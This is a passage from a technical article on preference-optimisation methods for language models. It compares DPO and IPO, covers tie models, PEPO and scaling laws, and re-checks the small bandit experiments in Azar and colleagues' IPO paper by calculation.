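P(y_w wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ) + 2ν · exp(−Δ/2))

P(tie) = 2ν · exp(−Δ/2) · P(y_w wins)

In both cases Δ = τh, and the loss is the negative log probability of the outcome the judge recorded. Chen and colleagues set α = log 3 and ν = 1, so two equally good outputs tie half the time.

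A recorded tie pulls the gap towards zero, and even a few ties can make it finite. Suppose nine of ten judges prefer y and the tenth declares a tie. If the developer drops the tie, the remaining labels are unanimous and the Bradley-Terry gap is infinite. Under the Rao-Kupper model with α = log 3, which includes the tie, the best-fitting gap is 3.3.

But the tie models don't stop the gap Δ from diverging for a pair that has only wins. Under both models, the win probability keeps rising towards 1 as Δ grows. The gap grows faster under Rao-Kupper than under Bradley-Terry because it must first overcome the threshold. In the gradient-flow calculation, a unanimous pair reaches a gap of 5.6 at t = 100 under Rao-Kupper, compared with 4.6 under Bradley-Terry. With one label per pair, a tie on one pair can limit the gap on another only through the network's shared weights.

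In the translation experiments, Chen and colleagues created ties by pairing the two different translations with the closest scores. For summarisation, they used an earlier DPO model to choose the ties. When they added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, the trained policy stayed closer to the reference policy but performed worse. With either tie model, the policy performed about as well as one trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and its KL divergence from the reference policy was lower.

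The following averages of τh come from held-out translation pairs at τ = 0.1, with standard deviations after the ± sign:

| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |
| Rao-Kupper, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 ± 4.3 | 0.0 ± 1.3 |
| Davidson, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 ± 5.8 | 0.0 ± 2.0 |

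DPO trained only on clear pairs was badly overconfident about ties. Its average reward gap on tied pairs was close to zero, but individual gaps were often large in either direction, and the implied preference probabilities were mostly near 0 or 1. Much of the improvement came from including tied pairs in the data, since ordinary DPO also gave much smaller gaps when trained on them. The tie models narrowed the spread on tied pairs further and avoided the loss in performance.

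### Distrusting high scores

Barla and colleagues aimed at a different problem, *over-optimisation*, in which the policy gets worse as it fits its training loss better. This can happen with finite scores. An answer that appears rarely in the data may get a high score by luck, and a policy that trusts the score will then produce the answer too often. Their method, PEPO, trains several DPO-style policies on separate parts of the data and trusts an answer only as far as the least favourable policy does. It has three parts:

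- The loss for each pair is −log σ(τh + s), where s is a positive shift that makes the required gap smaller.
- Training considers only policies for which the size of τh is at most 2R, where R is the assumed range of the true rewards.
- To generate an answer, PEPO takes the lowest probability that any policy in the group assigns to it, after a correction for each policy's scale, and rescales the results to add up to one.

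The limit on τh prevents an infinite gap. A fixed shift s alone would not, because −log σ(τh + s) still falls as h grows. Barla and colleagues' theoretical formula for s contains the logit of the observed win share, so s is also infinite for a unanimous pair. In their experiments, they set s by hand and found that its value made little difference.

They prove that PEPO's shortfall against any comparison policy, measured on the KL-penalised objective, is at most of the order of:

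√(C · exp(R) · X · A² / N)

X is the number of prompts, A is the number of possible answers and N is the number of preference pairs. The expression leaves out logarithmic factors. C measures coverage and is small if the data often contain the answers that the comparison policy favours. The equivalent guarantee for DPO requires the data to cover every possible policy well, including those that favour terrible answers.

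The guarantee does not extend to preferences with probability 1. If true rewards differ by at most R, no preference probability can exceed σ(R), and the amount of data the bound requires grows with exp(R). If the most certain preference has probability 0.99, exp(R) is 99; if it has probability 0.999999, exp(R) is about a million. The proof also covers only the tabular case, with a separate parameter for each prompt and answer. A language model has so many possible answers that the bound would be numerically useless, though it may still indicate the right kind of method.

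The experimental results are more encouraging. Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers from many language models, and compared each trained model with its starting model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of test instructions. At the best epoch for each method, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two rival methods for preventing over-optimisation won 70.7% and 82.8%. With enough policies in the group (three for Llama, two for the 7-billion-parameter models), PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off instead of falling as DPO's did. These runs used a faster approximation that combines the policies token by token, so they do not test the exact procedure in the proof. PEPO also has to run every policy in the group to generate an answer, and it leaves no single trained model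 for later stages to build on.

Barla and colleagues count IPO among the methods that sometimes help with over-optimisation but have no comparable guarantee. A finite target for h keeps the KL penalty effective, but a developer can't use it to tell which scores to trust.

### Do certain labels teach less?

A result from September 2026 may seem to contradict the whole argument about infinite rewards. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much true reward a policy can gain from M comparisons if its KL divergence from the starting policy may not exceed a budget K. They assume that true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that a fraction q of all outputs is relevant to any one prompt. The gain is then at most:

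s · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2qM)))

The same limit holds whether the better output always wins or wins with its Bradley-Terry probability, because neither step of the proof depends on how noisy the labels are. The first step shows that a policy within the budget can gain at most s√(2K), however good its information. The second uses the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M outputs, so the policy can do no better than pick the best relevant output among those. Aouad and colleagues also show that some datasets and policies achieve gains of this order under both kinds of label, although with noisy labels the constant depends on the amount of noise.

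In experiments, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of truth and trained smaller ones on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. With the smallest model and noise-free labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best reward achieved. With Bradley-Terry noise, which flipped 33.6% of the labels, it explained 95.1%. A curve in log M did about as well (99.0% and 95.4%), so the results for this model are better evidence of very slow growth than of the exact formula.

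None of this shows that the KL penalty can handle infinite scores, because the set-up avoids them in several ways. K is a hard limit, whereas τ sets the weight of a penalty that an infinite reward can always outweigh. With two equally likely outputs and K = 0.1, the winner's probability cannot exceed 0.72 even if its score is infinite. The theory also uses the average reward expected after seeing the labels, given a normal prior. For one certain comparison between two outputs, the average gap in reward is only 1.13s. The experiments trained each reward model for a single pass over the data, which is a form of early stopping. Their main test generated many answers and kept the one with the highest score, which depends only on how the scores rank the answers.

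The scaling law does agree with the earlier Best-of-N results, in which near-certain labels were good for ranking outputs but poor for deciding how far to move from π_ref. A developer can still fit Bradley-Terry scores and set that distance separately, with a hard KL budget or a cap on the gap.

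## How IPO replaces the logit with the win rate

The repairs in the previous section keep the Bradley-Terry scores and limit the damage that large ones can do. IPO changes what the policy maximises. Azar and colleagues set Ψ(p) = p in the ΨPO objective, which gives:

average of p(y ≻ y′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the policy's win rate against μ, and the "identity" in IPO's name is the function that returns its input unchanged.

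A win rate cannot exceed 1, and *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives this as the intuitive reason why IPO avoids DPO's problem. This also limits how far the best policy can move from π_ref. Staying at π_ref incurs no KL penalty, so the best policy's win rate must exceed π_ref's by at least the penalty, which is τ times its KL divergence from π_ref. The win rate can rise by at most 1, so the divergence is at most 1/τ. If μ and π_ref are the same, π_ref already wins half the time, and the bound falls to 1/(2τ).

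### From the best policy to a squared loss

Let W(y) be the win rate of a single output y, averaged over opponents from μ. The exact solution for ΨPO then becomes:

π_best(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(W(y)/τ) / Z

Two win rates differ by at most 1, so the relative odds of two outputs change by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). This bound is about 2.7 at τ = 1 and about 22,000 at τ = 0.1. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the limits of IPO's best policy for very small and very large τ hold without any condition on p, unlike the limits for DPO.

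A developer could estimate W(y) with a separate model and use it as the reward in ordinary RLHF. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid the cost of both steps and train directly on pairs, as DPO does. Taking the ratio of two outputs' probabilities removes Z and leaves an equation for the log-ratio gap:

h(y, y′) = (W(y) − W(y′))/τ

The best policy satisfies this equation for every pair of outputs. DPO would now put the gap into the Bradley-Terry model. IPO treats the equation as a regression problem and penalises the squared error:

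L(π) = average of (h(y, y′) − (W(y) − W(y′))/τ)², with y and y′ both from μ

This loss is zero at the best policy. Azar and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that this is its only minimum, local or global, if the sampling distribution μ and the reference policy give positive probability to the same outputs and the search covers only policies that do so too. If μ gives some outputs zero probability, many policies can reach zero loss, a problem covered in a later section.

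The proof describes a policy by one number s(y) per output, with probabilities proportional to exp(s(y)). The loss is then a sum of squared differences between these numbers, plus linear and constant terms, so it is convex. It is flat only in the direction that adds the same amount to every s(y), which leaves the policy unchanged.

The theorem assumes a free number for every output. In the shared weights of a real network, the loss need not be bowl-shaped.

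### Replacing win rates with single labels

Nobody observes W(y). For each pair, the dataset has a label I(y, y′), which is 1 if the judge preferred y and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues put the label where the difference in win rates was:

average of (h(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/τ)²

This looks like a mistake at first. In the earlier case of two equally likely outputs, where y₁ beats y₂ with p = 0.8, the label for (y₁, y₂) averages 0.8. But the win rates differ by only 0.3: they are 0.65 and 0.35, counting an output against itself as a tie.

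The error disappears because μ produces the pair in the opposite order just as often. The label for (y₂, y₁) averages 0.2, and reversing a pair changes the sign of h, so a target of 0.2/τ for the reversed pair is equivalent to −0.2/τ for the original. Averaging 0.8/τ and −0.2/τ gives 0.3/τ.

Proposition 3 in their paper proves that this works for any number of outputs. Write u(y) for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), so that h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′). When we expand the two squared losses, both contain the same h² term, and the terms without h do not depend on the policy. The losses can therefore differ only in the average of h times its target. With labels, this is:

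average of (u(y) − u(y′)) · I(y, y′)
= average of u(y) · W(y) − average of u(y′) · (1 − W(y′))
= average of (2W(y) − 1) · u(y)

The first step uses the fact that the label averages W(y) for a fixed y, and 1 − W(y′) for a fixed y′. The second uses the fact that y and y′ come from the same distribution. With true win rates, the corresponding quantity is:

average of (u(y) − u(y′)) · (W(y) − W(y′))
= 2 · average of u(y) · W(y) − 2 · (average of u) · (average of W)
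= average of (2W(y) − 1) · u(y)

This time the first step requires the two draws to be independent, and the second uses the fact that μ beats itself half the time. The results match, so the two losses differ only by a constant. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) confirmed the result in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* by setting the derivatives of the labelled loss to zero and solving the resulting linear equations, which gave the same best policy.

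The proof depends on how the developer collects the pairs. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) covers the case where the pairs come from one distribution and the opponents that define W come from another. The loss then needs a third output, y″, from the opponents' distribution. Its target is (I(y, y″) − I(y′, y″))/τ, which takes two labels instead of one.

Best-of-N datasets also break the symmetry, because different rules select the winner and the loser. IPO still has a finite target on such data, but the policy that minimises its loss may not have the best penalised win rate.

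Substituting labels for the win rate p also requires Ψ to be linear, because only then does applying Ψ to each label give an average of Ψ(p). Setting Ψ(p) = p² would also keep the objective bounded, but squaring a label of 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, so the squared labels average p, not p². The logit would turn every label into plus or minus infinity. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (Hu, He and Wipf, 2024) likewise points out that the shortcut follows from the particular way IPO defines its reward and will generally fail for other definitions.

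### The final loss and the algorithm

Each record supplies two terms to the labelled loss. With the winner first, the label is 1 and the gap is h. With the loser first, the label is 0 and the gap is −h. Averaging the two gives:

½ · [(h − 1/τ)² + h²] = (h − 1/(2τ))² + 1/(4τ²)

Using both orders makes the estimate less noisy, and the constant has no effect on training. The IPO loss is therefore:

loss(π) = average of (h − 1/(2τ))²

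The algorithm has four steps:

1. Freeze a copy of the starting model as π_ref, and start π from the same weights.
2. For a batch of pairs, compute the log-probability of each winner and loser under both models, and combine the four numbers into h.
3. Average (h − 1/(2τ))² over the batch.
4. Adjust the weights of π to reduce this average, and repeat with the next batch.

Whether the log-probabilities are sums or averages over tokens changes the results for language models, as a later section explains.

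At the start of training, h = 0 for every pair. With τ = 0.1 the target is h = 5, where the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's is exp(5), or about 148, times what it was under π_ref. If several judges label the same pair and a share q of them prefer y₁, the loss on that pair is lowest at h = (q − 0.5)/τ, so an even split gives a target of zero.

The published algorithm multiplies the squared error by τ, which does not move the minimum and simplifies the loss to −h + τh² plus a constant. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (2024) uses this form to compare IPO with another method. The first term rewards the policy for favouring the winner, and the second penalises any departure from π_ref. Because y and y′ are independent draws, the average of h² is twice the variance of u(y) under μ. The KL divergence in the original objective is the average of u(y)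 under π, so the two penalties are different quantities, even though they lead to the same best policy when Theorem 2 applies.

The IPO target fixes how far the policy shifts from π_ref towards the winner, so a policy can meet it and still prefer the loser if π_ref is badly wrong. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that this happens whenever π_ref favours the loser by more than 1/(2τ) in log-probability, and finds that reference models can favour losers strongly. For example, if π_ref makes the loser 1,000 times as likely as the winner, a policy that meets the target exactly at τ = 0.1 still makes the loser nearly seven times as likely.

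### The two-output case again

Let π_ref and μ again give two outputs a probability of 0.5 each. The win rates are 1/4 + p/2 for y₁ and 3/4 − p/2 for y₂, so the log-ratio gap is (p − 0.5)/τ. The best policy gives y₁ these probabilities:

| p | Gap at τ = 1 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.953 | 0.574 | 0.507 |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.993 | 0.620 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.512 |

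With the logit, every entry in the row for p = 1 was 1, regardless of τ. Here that row is almost the same as the row for p = 0.99, and τ has its full effect. Going from p = 0.99 to p = 1 adds 0.01 to the gap, whereas on the logit scale that step is infinite.

IPO can still be wrong about a pair with few labels. If the true p is 0.8 and the pair's only label favours y₁, the target is 0.5/τ instead of 0.3/τ, which is a finite error. Like label smoothing, IPO sets the same target whether a pair has one label or a thousand unanimous ones. For a unanimous pair considered in isolation, this target is the same as that of DPO smoothed with ε = 0.38 at the same τ.

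The finite target is unhelpful when everyone prefers one answer because it really is better. In the earlier arithmetic example, the best IPO policy at τ = 1 gives the incorrect answer 38% of the time. The developer can fix this by lowering τ, but that also weakens the penalty for every other prompt.

### How the gradients differ

The derivative of each loss with respect to h shows how training treats a pair at each stage. DPO pushes h upwards with strength τσ(−τh), and IPO with strength 1/τ − 2h. At τ = 1 the values are:

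| h | DPO's push | IPO's push |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −3 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | −9 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | −19 |

As a pair's margin grows, DPO's gradient shrinks but never reaches zero, so training keeps increasing the margin. IPO's gradient is zero at the target margin of 0.5 and changes sign above it, so training reduces a margin that has overshot. A pair can overshoot because a step was too large or because training on other pairs changed the shared weights.

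*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) places DPO and IPO in a family of methods that apply different convex loss functions to h. The logistic and exponential losses always push the gap wider. The hinge loss, used in SLiC, and a truncated squared loss stop widening the gap once it reaches a margin. The ordinary squared loss also stops there, and it narrows gaps that exceed the margin. These three losses keep the gap finite on unanimous pairs, so IPO's squared loss is not the only remedy for divergence. The paper also shows that the squared loss learns the win rate W(y), up to a constant, without any assumption about the true preferences.

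The pull can be a drawback. At h = 5 in the table, it is nine times as strong as the initial push, although the policy already ranks the pair correctly. If a network learns a general rule that separates some pairs widely, IPO uses some of the training to narrow those gaps again, which the truncated loss would not do.

*3D-Properties* (2024) gives the derivatives of the IPO loss with respect to the winner's and loser's probabilities. Both contain the error h − 1/(2τ), divided by π(y_w) for the winner and by π(y_l) for the loser, with opposite signs. If the loser is one tenth as likely as the winner, the loss is ten times more sensitive to a small change in the loser's probability. Both derivatives are zero when h reaches its target of 1/(2τ).

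### Why the same τ means different things

For two equally likely outputs, DPO's log-ratio gap is logit(p)/τ and IPO's is (p − 0.5)/τ. The last column below gives the τ at which DPO would produce the same gap as IPO at τ = 1:

| p | DPO's gap, τ = 1 | IPO's gap, τ = 1 | Matching τ for DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.10 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.30 | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.49 | 9.4 |
| 0.999999 | 13.82 | 0.50 | 27.6 |
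| 1 | infinite | 0.50 | none |

An experiment that runs both methods at τ = 1 therefore compares a loosely constrained DPO policy with a tightly constrained IPO policy. If IPO scores worse or DPO drifts further from π_ref, the difference in constraint may be the only reason. No single conversion factor corrects for this, because the ratio depends on p and real datasets contain many values of p. A fair comparison tunes τ separately for each method or compares policies at the same KL divergence.

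Tang and colleagues expand each loss around h = 0 and find that all the smooth losses behave like the squared loss there. In the notation used here, DPO at τ behaves approximately like IPO at τ/4 when the policy is close to π_ref, which agrees with the top rows of the table. The approximation fails as gaps grow.

Tang and colleagues also tested the prediction on a summarisation task, with an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. The losses reached similar peak win rates, but the squared losses peaked when the coefficient β was about 1 and most of the others when it was about 10. The paper's β equals 2τ for IPO and τ for DPO, so these values correspond to a τ of about 0.5 for IPO and 10 for DPO.

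The size of that difference is uncertain. Elsewhere in the same paper, Tang and colleagues put the best β for DPO at about 1, and with a different judge, every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1. In the first experiment, when β was large, the squared losses kept the policy closer to its starting point than the logistic loss did, as the theory predicts.

### Whether IPO does without scores

IPO's objective is the RLHF objective with the win rate W(y) as the reward. Azar and colleagues acknowledge this, and Hu and colleagues define IPO that way. IPO drops the Bradley-Terry assumption, because W(y) is an average and exists however inconsistent the judgements are. But W(y) is still one number per output, even though Azar and colleagues present IPO as a method that does not assume pointwise rewards can replace pairwise preferences. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech,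 and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, calls IPO "preference model free".

A policy gives each output a single probability, so the gap between A and C equals the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 0.8. If μ draws all three equally often, each has a win rate of 0.5, and the best IPO policy is π_ref. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* credits IPO with modelling non-transitive preferences like these. IPO can be trained on them, but the trained policy does not reflect that A beats B.

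The win rate has a long history as a score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) identifies it with the Borda score, named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it as a voting rule in the 18th century. Bradley-Terry scores rank outputs in the same order, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces a proof that this holds even if the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which requires:

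W(y) = average of σ(r(y) − r(y′)) over y′ from μ

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so outputs with higher scores have higher win rates. As long as the loss has a finite minimum and both outputs in each pair come independently from μ, the best DPO and IPO policies therefore raise the same outputs most relative to π_ref, but by different amounts.

The distances between win rates depend on μ. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.8 and both always beat C. If μ contains only A and B, their win rates differ by 0.3. If 90% of draws are C and the rest divide equally between A and B, the win rates are 0.965 and 0.935, a difference of only 0.03, because both outputs are mostly compared with C. The Bradley-Terry reward gap between A and B stays at 1.39. IPO would need a τ ten times smaller to separate A from B as far as before. Chen, He and colleagues prove a related result: under certain conditions,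 IPO separates the best outputs more widely when μ samples more often from the top of the ranking.

If the preferences do not follow the Bradley-Terry model, μ can also change the order. Suppose A beats both B and C with probability 0.6, and B beats C with probability 0.95:

| Share of A, B and C in μ | W(A) | W(B) | W(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

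A beats every rival, but under even sampling B has the higher win rate because it beats C by so much. Chen, He and colleagues prove that for any fixed μ there are preferences for which IPO fails to rank an overall winner like A first. For any given preferences with an overall winner, some μ does rank it first, but choosing that μ requires some prior knowledge of the preferences. Changing μ does not affect the order when preferences grow steadily stronger along a ranking, as they do under Bradley-Terry. DPO has the same weakness as IPO because its scores follow the same win rates.

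An online version of IPO makes the scores depend on the policy itself. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, draw both outputs from the current policy instead of a fixed μ, and a trained preference model labels them. Training settles only when the policy satisfies:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(W_π(y)/τ) / Z

W_π(y) is the win rate of output y against the policy π. Calandriello and colleagues show that such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win comparisons, subject to a KL penalty. Neither player can do better by switching to another policy. Each output still has one score, but the score changes as the policy improves, so an output that easily beat the starting model may score only about 0.5 by the end of training.

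## The original small-scale experiments, checked by calculation

Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on *bandits*, which here are problems with three or four possible outputs and no prompt. With so few outputs, we can calculate the policy that each loss should produce and compare it with the published result. The calculations support the main result, but two of the published examples do not match them.

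In all the tests, the policy has one adjustable number per output, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities. Azar and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01 with Adam, a gradient method that scales each step by the size of recent gradients. Each step used nine pairs drawn at random from the dataset, with replacement. They ran every setting with ten random seeds and several values of τ. The 95% confidence intervals were too narrow to see easily on the graphs. The calculations below assume that π_ref is uniform.

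### Three outputs in a clear order

The first dataset has three labels: a beats b, b beats c and a beats c. Azar and colleagues report that DPO moved all the probability to a at every τ they tried. Ford's condition predicts this, since a won every comparison it was in and nothing limits its score.

IPO has a finite answer, which we can find by least squares. Let d₁ be the log-ratio gap between a and b, and d₂ the gap between b and c. The gap between a and c must then be d₁ + d₂, and the total loss is:

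(d₁ − 1/(2τ))² + (d₂ − 1/(2τ))² + (d₁ + d₂ − 1/(2τ))²

No policy can meet all three targets, because if both neighbouring gaps were 1/(2τ), the gap between a and c would be twice its target. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2d₁ + d₂ = 1/τ and d₁ + 2d₂ = 1/τ, so both neighbouring gaps are 1/(3τ). They fall short of their targets by a third, and the gap between a and c exceeds its target by a third. The formula based on win rates gives the same answer, since a, b and c win 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6 of the time against a uniform μ. The resulting probabilities are:

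| τ | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

This agrees with the report that strong regularisation kept IPO from putting everything on one output.

DPO's loss leads to the same limit at every τ, but a run of fixed length may not reach it. Adam partly avoids the slowdown of plain gradient descent by dividing by a running average of the gradient's size, but with its usual settings that average shrinks by at most about 0.05% per step. By a rough estimate, the gap between a and b after 18,000 steps would be about 13 for τ = 1 and 1.7 for τ = 10, making the probability of a practically 1 in the first case and about 0.8 in the second. That is still far above the 0.34 that IPO gives at τ = 10.

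### Three outputs in a cycle

Three labels, one for each pair of outputs, form either an ordering or a cycle. Azar and colleagues mention the cycle (a beats b, b beats c, c beats a) but concentrate on the ordering. In the cycle, every output has the same win rate, so IPO returns the uniform policy at every τ, as in the earlier example. DPO does the same. The three gaps sum to zero because they lead back to the starting output, and the logistic loss is convex, so the total loss is smallest when all three gaps are zero.

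Changing a single label can therefore move DPO from the uniform policy to one that always chooses the same output. Suppose judges like all three outputs equally, so that each label is a coin toss. Six of the eight possible sets of labels form an ordering, and the other two form a cycle. In 75% of such datasets, DPO would put all its probability on an output that was no better than the others. IPO would also favour that output, but with a probability of only 0.45 at τ = 1.

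### The excluded output

Azar and colleagues also tested an output that never wins. They report that DPO pushes its probability to zero whatever the value of τ, while IPO lowers it gradually, by an amount that depends on τ.

The dataset printed for this test cannot produce that result. It contains two labels, a beats b and b beats a, so c does not appear. Both losses depend only on the gap between a and b, so the softmax parameter for c receives no gradient. Because the two labels contradict each other, the best gap is zero under both DPO and IPO. Starting from the uniform policy, both methods should leave all three probabilities at about 1/3, with small fluctuations because a batch of nine cannot contain equal numbers of the two labels.

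The mistake was already in the November 2023 preprint, where Azar and colleagues printed the same two pairs. They did not release their code, so readers cannot check which dataset they used.

The surrounding text gives some clues. It describes an output with no victories and says that the dataset leaves the pair of a and c unobserved. At least two datasets fit this description:

- a beats b, and c beats b, so b never wins.
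- a beats b, b beats a, and b beats c, so c never wins.

The first also matches the statement that there are two observed preferences, while the second keeps both printed labels and adds a third. They lead to the same probabilities. Under DPO, the output that never wins goes to zero and the other two go to 0.5 each. Under IPO, it ends up 1/(2τ) below the others in log-probability, so its probability is:

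1 / (1 + 2 · exp(1/(2τ)))

This is 0.003 at τ = 0.1, 0.23 at τ = 1 and 0.32 at τ = 10. The claim about excluded outputs is therefore correct for a dataset that contains one, and the error is probably in the paper's description of the dataset.

### Four outputs with a cycle among them

The last experiment uses known preference probabilities instead of a few labels. Azar and colleagues added it after the preprint. Each entry below is the probability that the output in the row beats the output in the column, and the final column averages the row to give the win rate against a uniform μ:

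| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| y₂ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| y₃ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| y₄ | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The first three outputs form a cycle, and y₄ beats each of them three times in four. Azar and colleagues report that IPO moves closer to the uniform reference policy as τ rises, but DPO does not. They also report that at τ = 0.1, IPO picks y₄ and DPO picks y₁. They attribute DPO's choice to the 0.99 in the first row, which they say skews the result heavily towards y₁.

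If every pair appears equally often, DPO should also pick y₄, because Bradley-Terry scores rank outputs by win rate and y₄ has the highest win rate. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this ranking result in *Distributional Preference Learning* for a loss with a squared penalty on the scores, which ensures that a minimum exists. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a short proof without the penalty.

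Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss numerically puts y₄'s score 0.85 above y₁'s, 1.11 above y₃'s and 1.37 above y₂'s. The best policies under uniform sampling are then:

| Method | τ | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 0.9998 |
| DPO | 1 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| DPO | 10 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| IPO | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
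| IPO | 1 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| IPO | 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

DPO and IPO rank the four outputs in the same order at every τ. Contrary to the published description, DPO also returns towards the uniform policy as τ rises, because none of the preferences in the table is certain, so the scores are finite and the KL penalty has an effect. DPO still moves further from the reference policy than IPO at each τ, as it did in the two-output case.

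### What might explain the published figure

The paper's explanation better fits an average of logits, where a single 0.99 has a large effect. According to Proposition 1, DPO maximises this average, but only when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and a cycle breaks that assumption. Even so, the average for y₁ is only 0.60, compared with 0.82 for y₄. For y₁ to have the higher average, it would have to beat y₂ with a probability above about 0.996.

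Under the actual DPO loss with uniform sampling, no probability of y₁ beating y₂ would be high enough, because y₁'s win rate would be only 0.50 even if it always beat y₂. Stopping early would not help either. At the start of training, the gradient raises the probability of outputs with a win rate above 0.5 and lowers the rest, and only y₄ is above 0.5.

Uneven sampling is a more promising explanation. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that when the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent the preferences exactly, the fitted scores depend on the distribution of the sampled outputs. But drawing some outputs more often than others is not enough to explain the figure, because both methods would still rank outputs by win rate against the same μ.

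The methods can disagree if the dataset contains some pairs far more often than others. Suppose it compares y₁ with y₂ n times as often as any other pair. Solving the Bradley-Terry equations shows that DPO prefers y₁ to y₄ once n exceeds about 22. IPO still prefers y₄ however large n becomes, though its margin in log-probability shrinks from 0.19/τ towards 0.005/τ. Such an imbalance would reproduce the reported choices, but the paper doesn't mention one. It is more usual to assume that every pair is compared equally often. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes the same number of votes for every pair in its analysis of sites that rank language models by public vote.

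A small random sample could also favour y₁. With one label for each of the six pairs, y₁ would win more comparisons than y₄ in about 16% of samples. In about 6%, y₁ would win all three of its comparisons, and DPO would collapse onto it at every τ, as the paper's description suggests. But IPO trained on the same labels would also rank y₁ first. Sampling noise therefore explains the difference only if the two methods were trained on different samples, or if some pairs appeared much more often than others in the sample.

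Without the code, we cannot tell which explanation is right, or whether the figure contains an error. In any case, DPO and IPO choose the same output under uniform sampling and differ in how far they move from the reference policy. The example is therefore not evidence that one near-certain preference makes DPO choose a worse output than IPO.

### From toy bandits to large models

The small experiments isolate the effect of the loss function well, because DPO and IPO use the same policy, data and optimiser, and there is no language model whose other properties could cause the difference in results. The three-output ordering is also a counterexample to the claim that a positive τ guarantees a finite best policy for DPO, and it holds however large the model is.

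Azar and colleagues go further and claim that these experiments are sufficient to prove that IPO is better suited than DPO to learning from sampled preferences. Whether IPO is better suited depends on what the developer wants from the policy. The graphs show how far each policy moves from the reference policy, but they don't measure the quality of its outputs.

A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose the true preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with a beating b and b beating c with probability 0.8 each, and a beating c with probability 0.94. Each pair gets one random label, and we train a policy on the three labels. Averaged over all possible sets of labels, these are the win rates against a uniform opponent under the true preferences:

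| Policy | Average true win rate |
|---|---|
| Uniform reference policy | 50.0% |
| IPO, τ = 1 | 54.0% |
| IPO, τ = 0.1 | 67.6% |
| DPO, any τ, trained to its limit | 68.3% |

DPO has the highest win rate here, although the KL penalty has no effect on it whenever the labels form an ordering. IPO comes close when τ is small. Unlike DPO, IPO lets the developer choose any point between the reference policy and near-certainty, which helps if moving away from the reference policy does harm that the labels do not measure. There is no such harm in this example, so staying closer to the reference policy only lowers the win rate.

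The experiments also train the policy on each label far more times than is usual for a language model. With 18,000 steps and nine pairs per step, each of the three labels in the ordering appears about 54,000 times. Language-model training often makes only a few passes through its data, so it may stop long before DPO approaches its limit. In the translation experiments described earlier, for instance, raising τ still greatly reduced DPO's log-ratio gaps even though every label was certain.

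A bandit policy has a separate number for each output, so it cannot generalise. A language model applies what it learns from one answer to others, including answers to new prompts. This may limit the gaps, but it may also spread a mistaken preference to answers that no judge compared. Calculations with three or four independent outputs cannot show which effect is stronger. Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

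## What IPO leaves uncontrolled

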